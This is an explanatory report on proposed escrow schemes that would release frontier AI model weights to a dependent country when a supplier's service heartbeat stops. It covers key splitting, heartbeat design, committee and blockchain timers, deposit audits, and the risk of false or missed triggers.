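# Dead-man switches that release AI model weights when service stops, and the risk of false triggering

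## What is a dead-man switch for AI access, and why would anyone want one?

A dead-man switch for AI access is a proposed guarantee for countries and companies that depend on an AI model they do not control. Someone other than the developer would hold a locked copy of the model, which would be unlocked for the dependent country if proof of continuing service stopped arriving. Nearly everyone who uses a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, reaches it over the internet on servers its developer controls. If the developer cuts off service, a ministry or bank abroad has no copy of the model to run. In June 2026, a US government order led the developer Anthropic to shut off its two most capable models for all users.

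The locked copy consists of the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help. The *supplier* is the company that serves the model and, when the two act together, the state whose law binds the company. The *recipient* is the country or organisation that the supplier has promised to give access.

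*Escrow* means that a third party holds a copy and hands it over only if agreed conditions are met. Here the copy is encrypted, so it is useless without the decryption key. Several *key holders* each have a share of that key, and a set number of them must act together to unlock the weights. A *heartbeat* is a message sent at fixed intervals to show that access continues, and the *timeout* is how long the heartbeat may be absent before the switch acts. In a *release-on-silence switch*, if no valid heartbeat arrives before the timeout runs out, the key holders unlock the weights and the recipient receives them.

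### Stopping on silence and releasing on silence

The name "dead-man switch" covers two kinds of device. The older kind stops a machine when its operator stops responding. A train driver keeps a pedal pressed, and the brakes go on if the driver collapses and releases it. The other kind, familiar from stories about whistleblowers, releases information. Someone leaves documents on a server, checks in every week, and arranges for the documents to go out if the check-ins stop. The switch for AI weights is of this second kind, because it releases the weights when service stops.

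This affects how much harm a mistake does. An engineer can build the pedal so that most defects, such as a broken connection, stop the train, just as a driver's collapse would. Because a stopped train is usually safe and the passengers are only late, the designer can accept a device that reacts too readily. A releasing switch has no harmless state to fall back on, since its response to silence is the most drastic thing it can do. If it reacts too readily, it releases the documents while their owner is on a long flight.

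European politicians use a third expression, "kill switch", for the danger itself. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, defines it as the power to disable or degrade a system by cutting off the access or updates it needs, through sanctions or export controls. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, said in June 2026 that one aim of new EU legislation was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. With a release-on-silence switch in place, the supplier could still use its kill switch, but it would lose sole possession of the model by doing so.

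### Two errors, one of them permanent

A heartbeat can go missing for different reasons. A *real cutoff* is a deliberate and lasting withdrawal of access, which the agreement exists to deter or remedy. A *technical failure* is a loss of service, or of the heartbeat alone, that nobody ordered, such as one caused by a faulty update or a severed cable. A *false trigger* is a release when there was no real cutoff. A *missed trigger* is a failure to release the weights after a real cutoff.

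A missed trigger leaves the recipient without the model just when the guarantee should have provided it. But the key holders can still unlock the escrowed copy a week late, or the supplier can restore the service. In September 2026 the White House ordered US companies to stop sharing their latest models with British safety officials. According to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), the White House had reversed the order by 11 October, and the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests such models, had regained access. The loss of access was temporary, though weeks without a model could matter a great deal to a hospital under cyberattack.

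A false trigger has no comparable repair. The recipient can copy the weights, and no inspection can prove that every copy is gone. Even if service returns an hour after the release, the recipient can keep the supplier's most valuable asset permanently. The British withdrawal was deliberate, but an agreement would have to define beforehand whether a few weeks count as "lasting". Under a switch with a ten-day timeout, Britain would have received the weights and kept them long after the quarrel ended.

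The damage can also reach people who never signed the agreement. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that Anthropic describes its Mythos model as able to find and exploit undiscovered flaws in every major operating system and web browser. After a release, the recipient would decide who may use such a model and would have the demanding job of protecting the file from thieves. Butcher quotes Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the AI Security Institute, as saying that even the AI companies lack the security to stop an adversarial country from stealing their models.

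Leicht's *Cut Off*, an essay on access to frontier AI, observes that a given level of capability may become very cheap within a year, even while the newest models grow more expensive to run. A false trigger that released last year's model would therefore harm the supplier somewhat less than one that released this year's. For the same reason, the older copy would be a weaker guarantee.

### What the recipient and the supplier stand to gain

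The recipient wants a remedy that still works when the supplier's promises fail. Ordinary contracts offer weak protection because, as Chavez points out, a US sanctions order overrides any conflicting contract, so no American provider can guarantee that its services will stay on. Only the US government could give that assurance, by binding itself. Escrowed weights would give the recipient the model itself rather than the money a lawsuit might eventually bring.

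The released weights would provide only a reduced form of access, however. The copy would receive no further updates or support from its developer, and the recipient could make little use of it without a great deal of hardware. Leicht stresses that each additional user of a frontier model requires so much computation that Anthropic sought spare capacity in other firms' data centres, including one owned by its rival xAI. The recipient's chips may also be American, as Chavez notes of European-owned services generally.

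A supplier's reasons for agreeing to a switch are less obvious. The best one is that customers who do not believe its promises may leave, and the switch makes those promises more believable because the supplier would lose control of its weights by breaking them. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance on a June 2026 workshop it held with the Carnegie Endowment, describes countries seeking "assured access" to foreign models while building some capacity of their own in case that access fails. It adds that the United States is often not seen as a credible long-term partner, and that without trust, assurances matter less than mutual leverage. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) warns that Europeans may find Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, irresistible.

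Other arrangements pursue the same credibility with less at stake:

- **Data centres as a pledge.** Leicht proposes that US allies offer American companies cheap or guaranteed energy for data centres, in exchange for contracts that promise access to frontier models. A company that broke the contract would be left with an expensive building and no electricity.
- **A period of continued service.** CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash*, from a Washington think tank, mentions statements suggesting that cloud services would run for at least six months after a kill switch was thrown. The strategist Ansgar Baums has suggested that American cloud companies might sell such a buffer as reinsurance, leaving time for diplomacy.
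- **Giving up the means.** Chavez recalls that Washington stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, and in 2007 committed to building future satellites without the ability to do so.

A mistake under either of the first two would be far easier to undo. If a host country wrongly cut the power to a data centre, it could restore it the same afternoon. Releasing escrowed weights is a harsher penalty, which makes the promise more believable but an accident much worse.

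### The requests for guaranteed access in 2026

Demand for guaranteed access grew quickly in 2026. In the spring Anthropic restricted Mythos to 12 named partners, mainly US technology companies and banks, and a little over 40 other organisations. The British institute also had access, and the EU later received an offer, but most governments had no access and no offer. Chatham House warned on 3 June, nine days before the suspension, that even a country that aligned itself with a superpower had no guarantee of getting the most advanced models in a crisis.

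At the opening dinner of the G7 summit of wealthy democracies in Evian, France, on 15 June, representatives of several countries raised the idea of wider access to advanced American AI models, mainly with the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). Selected "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, would receive the models despite the restrictions on foreign use. One stated purpose was to strengthen cyber defences against rivals such as China. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that the potential of the technology "should be available for all countries", according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google joined a working lunch on 17 June, according to techpartner.news' *G7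 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. The talks were exploratory, and The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reported that nothing had been agreed.

The European Union tried later that month, when its most senior digital policy official, Roberto Viola, travelled to Washington to sign the Pax Silica declaration, which brought the EU into an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. Reiners writes that Viola's "number one ask" was guarantees of future access to US chips and models, and that he went home without even an informal one. The EU had obtained an informal assurance that membership would not oblige it to copy American export controls on chips. Viola warned at the time that limits on frontier models could harden Europe's position by feeding the fear that outsiders can turn critical technology on and off (Dinzeo 2026, *EU tech head pitches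 digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break*). In July the Commission published an action plan that seeks "structured mechanisms" for secure access to advanced AI, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

Some observers think the fear behind these requests is exaggerated. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the June order, whether justified or clumsy, was not a deliberate kill switch against Europe. Reiners calls it a knee-jerk response to a reported security flaw, and thinks a White House bent on coercing its allies has less self-destructive tools. If they are right, the case for a switch that releases weights when service stops is weaker, because deliberate cutoffs are rarer than the debate implies and a larger share of the interruptions that could trigger the switch would have some other cause.

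The officials in these accounts wanted assurance that the service would stay on. They did not ask for weights either, and a copy of the model in a foreign vault would have been a much larger request.

### The nearest existing commitment

No dead-man switch that releases frontier model weights is publicly known to exist, so claims about how one would behave rest on analogies with other systems and guarantees. The closest commitment from a large technology company is Microsoft's, which covers cloud software. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to store back-up copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal rights they would need to use it, so that they could keep services running if a court ever required Microsoft to suspend them. Two such partners were already preparing their own data centres: Bleu in France and Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the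 software company SAP, in Germany.

Like a release-on-silence switch, the plan keeps a copy beyond the reach of the dispute, but it differs in most other respects. The promise covers code and does not mention model weights. Microsoft did not name an independent third party to hold the copies, so the arrangement may not be escrow in the strict sense. Most importantly, a court-ordered suspension gives the partners a claim to the code. There is no heartbeat, and an outage would give them no such claim, however long it lasted. The plan is therefore a form of *positive confirmation*, a rule that silence alone is not enough and that someone must also affirm the cutoff before release.

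This caution makes the trigger narrow. The June 2026 order to Anthropic came from the Commerce Department, not a court. Microsoft has promised to fight any government's suspension order in court, so a ruling might eventually follow, but the April 2025 wording doesn't cover the time before one. A later agreement goes further. Bloomberg Law's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* reported on 18 November 2025 that SAP would keep Microsoft's services running for Delos Cloud's government clients in emergencies that include sanctions. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft and SAP sign deal to keep EU cloud running*, the memorandum of understanding lets Delos use the necessary Microsoft code if a non-European government restricts services to particular European customers. Government action can therefore trigger access without a court ruling, but silence alone still cannot.

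It is unclear how much of the Swiss plan exists. An undated Microsoft announcement lists commitments already carried out, including the European board of directors and the resilience clauses in government contracts, but not the code repository. On another undated page, written in November 2025 or later, Microsoft still told Swiss customers that it "will store" the copies. *One year on* (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026), Microsoft's April 2026 progress report, confirmed that the pledge to contest suspension orders was now legally binding in contracts with European governments and the Commission. It also described the Delos partnership as launched, but did not mention the Swiss repository. Progress has been more visible in products that run on the customer's premises, where a cutoff would remove less. In October, *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc,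 2026) reported that Microsoft was making its Foundry Local and GitHub Enterprise Local software available on customers' own hardware.

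## How would the switch work, step by step?

Engineers could build a dead-man switch for model weights from existing parts. Most come from cryptography and from schemes for passing on cryptocurrency after its owner dies, so any claim that they would work for weights rests on analogy. The recipient would keep the encrypted weights, and each key holder would keep only a share of the key.

### Locking the weights

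The supplier generates a random key, typically 256 bits long, and encrypts the weights with it. The encrypted file, or *ciphertext*, is about as large as the original. Developers rarely publish the size of closed models, but an open one indicates the scale. Moonshot AI's launch post *Kimi K3* describes a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and a user's post on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, gives the size of the released file as about 1.56 terabytes. A ten-gigabit-per-second line would transfer that in about 21 minutes.

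The recipient can store the ciphertext from the first day. If it stayed on the supplier's servers, a government that ordered the service shut off could also order the file deleted. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines escrow as a way for the United States to back up its commitments on AI, warns that whoever controls an escrow might destroy its contents, and that a state with powerful AI might steal its deposit back. Keeping several copies of the ciphertext in different places would make both harder. An attacker would then target the shares of the key.

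Edward Snowden, who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency, separated file and key in the same way. Schneier writes in *Snowden's Dead Man's Switch* that Snowden gave encrypted copies of the documents to various people and set up an automatic system to distribute the key if something happened to him. Once a supplier hands over the encrypted weights, nobody can make the recipient give them back, so from then on the supplier must protect the key as carefully as the weights themselves.

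### Splitting the key among seven holders

The usual way to split a key is a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola. Two points are not enough to reconstruct a parabola, and polynomials of higher degree need still more points (Ethereum Blog, 2014). To let any *t* of *n* holders rebuild a secret, the supplier hides the secret in a polynomial of degree *t* − 1 and gives each holder one point on the curve.

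Take seven key holders and a threshold of five. To keep the numbers small, suppose that the key is 6 and that only remainders after division by 11 count. The supplier picks the other four coefficients at random and gets, say:

f(x) = 6 + 3x + 2x² + 5x³ + x⁴ (mod 11)

Holder 1 receives f(1), which is 6. Holders 2 to 7 receive 10, 7, 10, 1, 8 and 6. The key is f(0), which nobody receives. If holders 1 to 5 pool their shares, they can calculate it:

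5·6 − 10·10 + 10·7 − 5·10 + 1·1 = −49, which leaves 6 (mod 11)

The multipliers depend only on which five holders take part. If holder 5 stays away, the other four can work out that the key equals 5 plus holder 5's share, but that share could be any number from 0 to 10, and so could the key. Four shares therefore give no information about the key. A real system does the same arithmetic with numbers of about 256 bits.

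With this threshold, the release still works if two holders are missing but fails if three are. Any five holders who collude can rebuild the key at any time, even while heartbeats are arriving. Raising the threshold makes collusion harder but makes the release more likely to fail, because the number of colluders needed and the number of missing holders that would block the release always add up to eight. Lowering it does the opposite. The last column below assumes that each holder has an independent one-in-ten chance of being unreachable.

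| Threshold (of 7) | Absences that block release | Colluders who can force it | Chance that too few holders respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 2.6% |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 15% |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 52% |

It is optimistic to assume that the holders would act independently. Three holders in one country could all receive the same court order, which would block the release under a threshold of five. The agreement would need to spread the holders across several legal systems.

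The holders who force a release need not all be dishonest. Symbolic Software's *How Verifpal Finds a 3-of-5 Threshold-Signature Forgery* (2026) describes a test case for Verifpal, a program that searches security protocols for attacks. In the test case, one of five shares has leaked and an attacker can trick two honest holders into signing, which together meet the threshold of three. The example concerns signatures, but the same addition applies to a decryption key. If the threshold is five, two stolen shares and three deceived holders are enough.

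A supplier who regrets the scheme could also sabotage it at the start by handing out worthless shares. *Verifiable secret sharing* guards against this by letting each holder check that its share lies on the same curve as everyone else's. *ETHTID* (Stengele, Raiber and colleagues, 2021) uses it in a system for disclosing information on a set date, because without it some groups of holders could recover a wrong key. In *Baryonic Keys and the Inheritance of Crypto-Assets* (Prost, 2026), the owner publishes a commitment to each share and a *hash* of the secret, which is a short fingerprint that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. These expose any holder who later submits a false share, but catching a dishonest supplier would still require the curve check.

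### What makes a heartbeat valid

The supplier sends a heartbeat message to every key holder, perhaps once a day. The supplier signs it with a private key, and each holder checks the signature against the matching public key. Deciding what the message should attest is harder than choosing its format.

A signature alone would not stop someone from recording one heartbeat message and resending it every day. Each heartbeat therefore carries a counter, and holders reject any number they have already seen. But a supplier planning a cutoff could sign a thousand numbered heartbeats in advance and have a machine send one each day after the service ended. To prevent this, the holders can publish a *challenge* each day, an unpredictable number that the day's heartbeat must contain. The supplier could still sign a false statement each day. The challenge also adds a risk of false triggering, because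 messages must now travel in both directions and a fault in either direction looks like a missed heartbeat.

The holders also need a clock that neither party can alter. If a holder's clock jumped forward by a month, the timeout would run out at once. *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer, 2017) similarly requires a write-protected clock in each device, because malicious software might otherwise reset it. The paper uses heartbeats to detect small networked devices that someone has taken away to tamper with. A device needs each heartbeat to obtain the next, so one that is absent for a whole period can never rejoin.

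That rule would be far too strict for releasing weights, because a switch has to tolerate missed heartbeats. Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer themselves criticise an earlier protocol in which one failed transmission was enough to make a healthy device, and the whole network with it, count as compromised.

A *hash chain* does this, and it makes each heartbeat very cheap to check. Al Barat, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SpexPay*, use one to bill for radio spectrum: a device sends a heartbeat every five minutes to show that it is still using a channel. In an escrow the supplier would build the chain. It would pick a random last value, y_L, and work backwards with a hash function H:

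y_(i−1) = H(session, i−1, y_i)

The calculation ends at y_0, which the supplier signs and publishes. To send heartbeat *i*, the supplier reveals y_i. The holder hashes that value once and compares the result with the last value it accepted. Nobody else can produce y_i ahead of time, because doing so would require running H in reverse. If heartbeats 3 and 4 are lost and heartbeat 5 arrives, the holder hashes back from y_5 through y_4 and y_3 to y_2. If the result matches the y_2 it already accepted, the missing heartbeats count as authentic too.

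Generating the chain takes very little computation. Al Barat and colleagues generated 300 values, enough for a day of beats sent every five minutes, in 0.14 milliseconds on a desktop computer and 0.59 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. With seven key holders and one message a day, ordinary signatures would also be practical. The chain's lower computation becomes useful when the checking is done on a blockchain, where every step incurs a fee.

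Two features of the chain that cause no trouble in spectrum billing would matter in an escrow. First, the supplier computes the entire chain beforehand, so a machine could keep revealing values long after a cutoff. Using a fresh challenge instead would require a signature again. Second, the chain runs out. If a supplier sent one value a day from a chain of 365 and forgot to publish a new y_0, it would have no value to send on day 366, even if its service was working normally.

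### The release rule

Each key holder runs the same rule on its own machine:

```
when a heartbeat arrives:
    if its signature, counter and challenge are correct:
        last_valid = clock.now()
        withdraw my notice of silence

every hour:
    if clock.now() - last_valid > TIMEOUT:
        post my notice of silence
    if my notice stands and at least t notices stand:
        send my share to the recipient
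```

The code doesn't check why the signal stopped, so a severed cable, an expired certificate and a presidential order all trigger the release once the timeout has passed.

The notices keep the recipient from accumulating shares during temporary faults. If each holder simply sent its share when its own timer ran out, three of the seven might lose contact with the supplier for a fortnight, send their shares and then reconnect. The recipient would keep those three shares and need only two more, at any later date, to complete the set. With notices, no holder sends its share until five of them agree that the heartbeats have stopped, so a network fault that cuts off up to four holders releases no shares. The threshold does not protect against a fault at the supplier's end, which stops the heartbeats to all seven holders at once.

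Once the shares have gone out, a late heartbeat changes nothing. Prost includes a deliberation period that begins when enough witnesses have reported a death. One signed message from the owner during this period stops the process. Prost recommends that the period last weeks.

His design also requires positive confirmation of death and enforces it mathematically. The key that opens the will combines a secret shared among the registrars, who correspond to the key holders, with a measurement of a physical object, such as a glass disc. A few custodians keep copies of the object, and if none of them confirms the death, the process aborts even though the owner has stayed silent. A switch for weights could divide its key in a similar way, without the glass disc, by giving one half to the key holders and the other to a body that must first declare a cutoff. The switch would then no longer release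 on silence alone, and that body could block every release by doing nothing.

### Who runs the timer

The simplest arrangement is a single escrow agent, perhaps a bank or a law firm, that keeps the whole key and watches for heartbeats. If a heartbeat fails to arrive, the agent can use judgement, for example by telephoning the supplier to ask what happened. But the agent is one organisation with one set of staff, under one legal system. Prost (2022), in *On the Heritage of Crypto Assets*, objects that leaving keys in a sealed envelope with a lawyer makes everything depend on that lawyer's integrity and competence. For an asset as valuable as a frontier model, a bribe, a burglary or a government order directed at the agent would be enough to release the weights or block their release.

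A committee of key holders, as in the pseudocode, removes the single point of failure. Similar services already exist for other secrets. In one, described in Sui's *Key Server Operations for Decentralized Server Type*, independent operators each keep a share of the key, while applications interact with what looks like one server. But committee members could agree in private to rebuild the key before the set time. Stengele and colleagues state that their system depends on members not doing this, and that nobody can stop them from communicating in secret. They propose deposits that members forfeit for misconduct.

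The third possibility is a blockchain contract, a program that many computers run jointly so that no single operator can alter the outcome. The number of blocks rises steadily, so it can serve as a public clock, and the blockchain also provides a public record of every heartbeat. The contract can hold deposits and pay them out by rule. Stengele and colleagues point out that it cannot keep data secret, so key holders are still necessary. They calculate that a council of more than 200 members would be feasible on Ethereum, a large public blockchain. Kill Cord, an earlier project that they describe, is closer to a dead-man switch because the owner postpones disclosure by checking in with the contract.

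Sarcophagus is a working example of the blockchain approach, for documents and cryptocurrency. The sender encrypts a file twice. The inner layer opens only with the recipient's private key, and the outer layer only with the key of an operator, whom the project calls an archaeologist. The sender must renew the outer layer by set dates. If a date passes without renewal, the archaeologist removes that layer and the recipient can open the rest. Renewal therefore serves as the heartbeat, and Prost's 2022 paper compares such a switch to a time capsule whose owner keeps moving the opening date. *Sarcophagus* (Machart, 2022), written for one of the project's investors, gives an hour or a year as possible intervals. An archaeologist who decrypts early or late can lose part of a deposit, and one who acts on time earns a bounty. In January 2022, spreading a file over several archaeologists was still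 planned for the next version, but by September Prost described users choosing one or more.

For weights, the supplier would renew the encryption of the small key and leave the enormous weights file unchanged. The inner layer is worth copying no matter who runs the timer, because five colluding key holders could remove the outer layer but still couldn't read the weights without the recipient's help. *Inheritance and Blockchain* (2022) points out that the sender must know the recipient beforehand and the recipient must already have suitable keys. A government can meet both conditions more easily than a child heir can, but it would lose access to the model if it lost its private key.

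Deposits look too weak for this purpose. According to Prost, registrars' deposits stop protecting an owner's identity as soon as a bribe exceeds what the registrars expect to lose, and nobody would detect the collusion. Few operators could afford a deposit that matches the value of frontier weights. A committee of named institutions in several countries, with reputations to protect and legal duties to meet, therefore seems better than anonymous operators. The committee could still use a blockchain as a shared clock and logbook, if the supplier accepted the risk that someone might pay to keep its heartbeats off the chain.

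### The first formal treatment

According to *Dead Man's Switch Cryptography* (Banerjee, Bozhko and colleagues, July 2026), nobody had previously given dead-man switches a precise mathematical definition. The paper examines how cryptography can decide what happens to a long-lived secret when its only keeper dies. It defines two modes, *release*, in which the chosen nominees and nobody else receive the secret, and *delete*, in which the system provably destroys it.

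Both modes rely on a committee whose members change over time. At intervals, the current members pass the secret to their successors by creating new shares, and the keeper controls this process while alive. The construction extends a 2020 scheme by Benhamouda and colleagues, which withstands an attacker who controls roughly a quarter of the participants at any one time. It also uses a YOSO ("you only speak once") protocol, in which each member sends a single round of messages and then stops participating, so an attacker gains little by corrupting a member afterward.

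Banerjee and colleagues prove both constructions secure in the *universal composability* framework, which means that each behaves as a perfectly honest trustee would, even when other protocols run alongside it. The proofs assume, as is standard in cryptography, that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard to solve. The release mode also needs a reliable directory linking people to their public keys, and zero-knowledge proofs, which let a member show that a message is correct without revealing the secret behind it.

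The definition models the death of a secret's sole keeper, which is very different from the withdrawal of an AI service. Unlike a dead keeper, a supplier that falls silent may return within days. After a real cutoff, the supplier also still has the weights, along with lawyers and perhaps a government that wants to stop the release. Delete mode would do little here, because destroying the escrowed copy would leave the supplier's original untouched. The proofs can support the claim that shares stay secret and reach the right people, but they do not help anyone decide whether silence means a cutoff.

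Changing committees would still be useful, since some key holders will stop wanting to take part in an escrow that lasts several years. Oasis, a blockchain project, specifies a regular handoff in which an old committee transfers its shares to a new one and randomises them in the process. Old shares can't be combined with new ones, so a thief would have to collect enough shares between two handoffs. Large, randomly chosen committees are also getting more practical. *Towards Practical Committee Sizes in YOSO MPC* (Kędzior, Mielniczuk and Venturi, 2026) improved on the estimates of the 2020 work by 70–80%. A switch with seven named institutions would need that advance less than an open network would.

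### Showing that the deposit is genuine and current

The recipient cannot inspect the file it is storing, which might contain last year's model, a deliberately weakened one or random data. It would find out only after a cutoff, when complaining would no longer help.

No calculation on the ciphertext alone can show whether it contains the weights used in the live service, so an independent auditor would have to see the weights before the supplier encrypted them. The auditor could run them on a set of test questions and compare the answers with those of the live service. The answers probably wouldn't match exactly even if the weights were identical, because models usually generate text partly at random and suppliers add filters and hidden instructions. A better check would be to fingerprint the weights on the supplier's production servers and confirm that the deposited file has the same fingerprint.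 The auditor would then watch the encryption and publish fingerprints of the unencrypted and encrypted files.

The auditor must also confirm that the holders' key opens this particular file. Banerjee and colleagues include *key-committing* encryption in their release mode, which prevents anyone from preparing a ciphertext that opens to different contents under different keys.

Even an honest deposit can become unusable, because key holders may lose their shares or go out of business, and nobody would notice until the day of release. Prost has each custodian publish a reading from its physical object once a year. The network checks the reading against a commitment recorded at the start, so that the owner can replace a custodian who fails. He also provides a rehearsal on an inheritance of small value. The parties to a weights escrow could rehearse with a small, harmless model to find out whether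 any five of the seven key holders could rebuild a key. For the ciphertext itself, cryptographers have *proofs of retrievability*, short calculations by which a storage provider shows that it still has the complete file. These proofs don't test whether the file is useful, so a provider would pass even if the deposited file contained only zeros.

Each new version of the model needs a new file and a new audit. If the supplier also creates a new key each time, all seven holders have to receive and check new shares. Stengele and colleagues avoid this by having the committee jointly generate a key pair. Anyone can encrypt to the public key immediately, while the private key exists only as shares. A supplier could lock every new version with the same public key without giving the holders new shares. But if the holders ever rebuilt the private key, it could open every version locked with that public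 key, including later ones, unless the committee made a new pair after each release.

Separate keys make it easier to retire an old model. The recipient can keep the old ciphertext indefinitely, so the holders have to destroy its key. Rebuilding the key takes five of the seven shares, so three holders can destroy it by deleting theirs. Nobody can prove that they deleted a share, so the supplier has to trust that at least three holders really did.

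The old deposit should stay live until the auditor approves the new one, or the recipient will have no protection in between. The agreement also needs a deadline for replacing the deposit. Otherwise a supplier could send valid heartbeats for a year while the deposit fell further behind the model on sale. Holders could enforce the deadline by rejecting heartbeats from a supplier whose deposit is out of date, but an audit that overran by a few weeks could then cause a false trigger.

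### What the recipient needs besides the weights

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, call possession of the weights "necessary but not sufficient" for a fallback. They report that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, for Kimi K3. A smaller setup is enough to start with. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a set of instructions for a widely used program that serves models, gives an example with two servers of Nvidia H200 chips. A single eight-chip server has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, too little for the model's 1.56-terabyte file. The 64-accelerator figure is a better guide for a ministry with thousands of staff. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic capacity to run models for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

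The model also needs software that fits it. Before Kimi K3's weights came out, Northflank, a cloud company, listed what customers would need to run it themselves. Besides the weights, the list included a licence, configuration files, the tokenizer (which converts text into the units the model processes), deployment guidance and a version of vLLM adapted to the model's unusual design. For an open model, volunteers and chip makers help write that software. The equivalent for a closed model may exist only inside the supplier, so the escrow would have to contain it too. The auditor would then have to check that an outside team could get the model running from the deposit alone. Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to test regularly whether they can switch their security-critical work from a foreign service to a model hosted at home. Since a recipient could not run locked weights, it could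 practise the switch with an open model of similar size.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that someone who obtains a model's weights could remove its safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version. It suggests specialised hardware to protect the weights physically. If the escrow delivered the model inside such hardware, the recipient could run it but not copy the weights. A false trigger might then be partly reversible, because the supplier could ask for the machines back. However, the hardware would have to work without the supplier's permission, or the supplier could still stop the model from running.

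## What exactly should the heartbeat prove?

A valid heartbeat proves that somebody with the supplier's signing key was at work that day, but not that people in the recipient country can use the model. On 26 June 2026, the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the less restricted of the two suspended models, for a set of American organisations. Four days later, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company was still working with the government to extend access to its other partners, including the international ones. A heartbeat stating that Mythos 5 was in service would have been true on each of those days, but a foreign partner that relied on it would have had neither the model nor a claim to the weights.

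Conversely, if the server that sends the heartbeats breaks down, the timeout starts even though every user can still use the model.

Suppliers can already block one country while serving others. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that customers in China, Russia and Iran cannot reach OpenAI's programming interface directly. Even when run from inside the recipient country, a simple test can mislead. Monitoring programs usually check for the status code 200, which means that a web request succeeded. Fable 5, the more restricted of the two suspended models, has *safety classifiers*, smaller AI systems that screen requests. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the customer's program still receives a 200 when a classifier declines a request. A simple monitor would therefore report that the service was working even if every request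 was declined.

### The parts of continued access

An agreement could define continued access to mean that the named users can send an agreed volume of requests to the agreed model at the agreed price, that the answers are as good as those comparable customers in the supplier's own country receive, and that new models arrive within a fixed time of their launch there. Each part needs its own measurement, and with each, the supplier could keep to the wording while withholding the service.

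A sample of ministries, hospitals and companies could each send a request every day to check that users still have service. If all the test accounts belonged to ministries, the supplier could keep those open and close everyone else's. Testing only by location could also miss a cutoff, because the June order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Access can also differ by sales channel. Fable 5 came back on Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, but customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer.

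The model's name is weak evidence of the version, since a supplier can change what runs under it. The auditor's fingerprint of the production weights is better evidence, but it would not have distinguished Fable 5 from Mythos 5 in the June dispute. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model with the same weights, so the agreement would also have to specify the safeguards around the weights.

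If the heartbeat measured only volume, in requests or in *tokens* (the short pieces of text that models process), a supplier could meet a daily quota by cutting each request short. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) built a test for this and applied it to ten gateways, companies that resell access to several suppliers' models. In a conversation of 25 turns, they gave the model an identity and a user's preference, changed the preference halfway through, and asked about both at the end. If its answers didn't reflect this information, the model may have received only part of the conversation.

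To check the price, Lin and colleagues count the tokens themselves, multiply by the published rates and compare the result with the bill. But a supplier can charge more without raising its rates, for example by billing for refused requests. According to AWS's page *Claude Fable 5.1*, whether customers pay for a refused request depends on the category of the refusal and on whether the model had begun to answer.

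Dates are enough to establish the delay after launch, provided that the two sides agree on what counts as a launch. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, so a promise covering every "generally available" model would not have included it, however long the recipient waited.

Quality is the hardest part to measure. It is also where a supplier could take away the most without anyone noticing.

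Only a severe shortfall should trigger a release. If the supplier raises the price by a tenth, a refund is enough, but a thousandfold increase would amount to a cutoff. Each part therefore needs a strict limit that leads to compensation and a very loose one that stops the heartbeat. Using the strict limit for both would also cause many accidental failures. If six tests run each day, each with an independent 1% chance of failing by accident, at least one would fail on about 6% of days.

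### Who should send the signal

The supplier could attest that access continues, the recipient could sign receipts for the service it gets, or a third party could send test queries and report the results.

| Source of the signal | Who gains by lying | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's attestation | A supplier that has cut off the recipient and wants to keep the weights locked | Missed trigger |
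| Recipient's receipts | A recipient that still has access and wants the weights as well | False trigger |
| Third party's test queries | Whichever side can bribe or pressure the tester | Either |

The supplier knows best what it is serving and to whom, but its own conduct is in question. Penalties for a false attestation would help only if someone else could show that it was false.

Receipts signed by the recipient would give it control of the trigger. The recipient knows whether it was served, but even with perfect service it could take the model whenever it liked by refusing to sign and waiting for the timeout. The temptation would be greatest for a country that already planned to leave the supplier and had little goodwill to lose. The supplier could produce server logs to show that it had delivered the service, but it could also have forged them. Cryptographers have shown that two parties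 alone cannot guarantee a fair exchange of goods for receipts, so a third party has to witness the delivery.

A signed receipt is still good evidence that the service arrived, because the recipient gives up a chance to obtain the weights by signing. A recent receipt could therefore block a release, without a missing receipt causing one. However, a recipient with poor service might sign a false receipt for fear of losing what was left.

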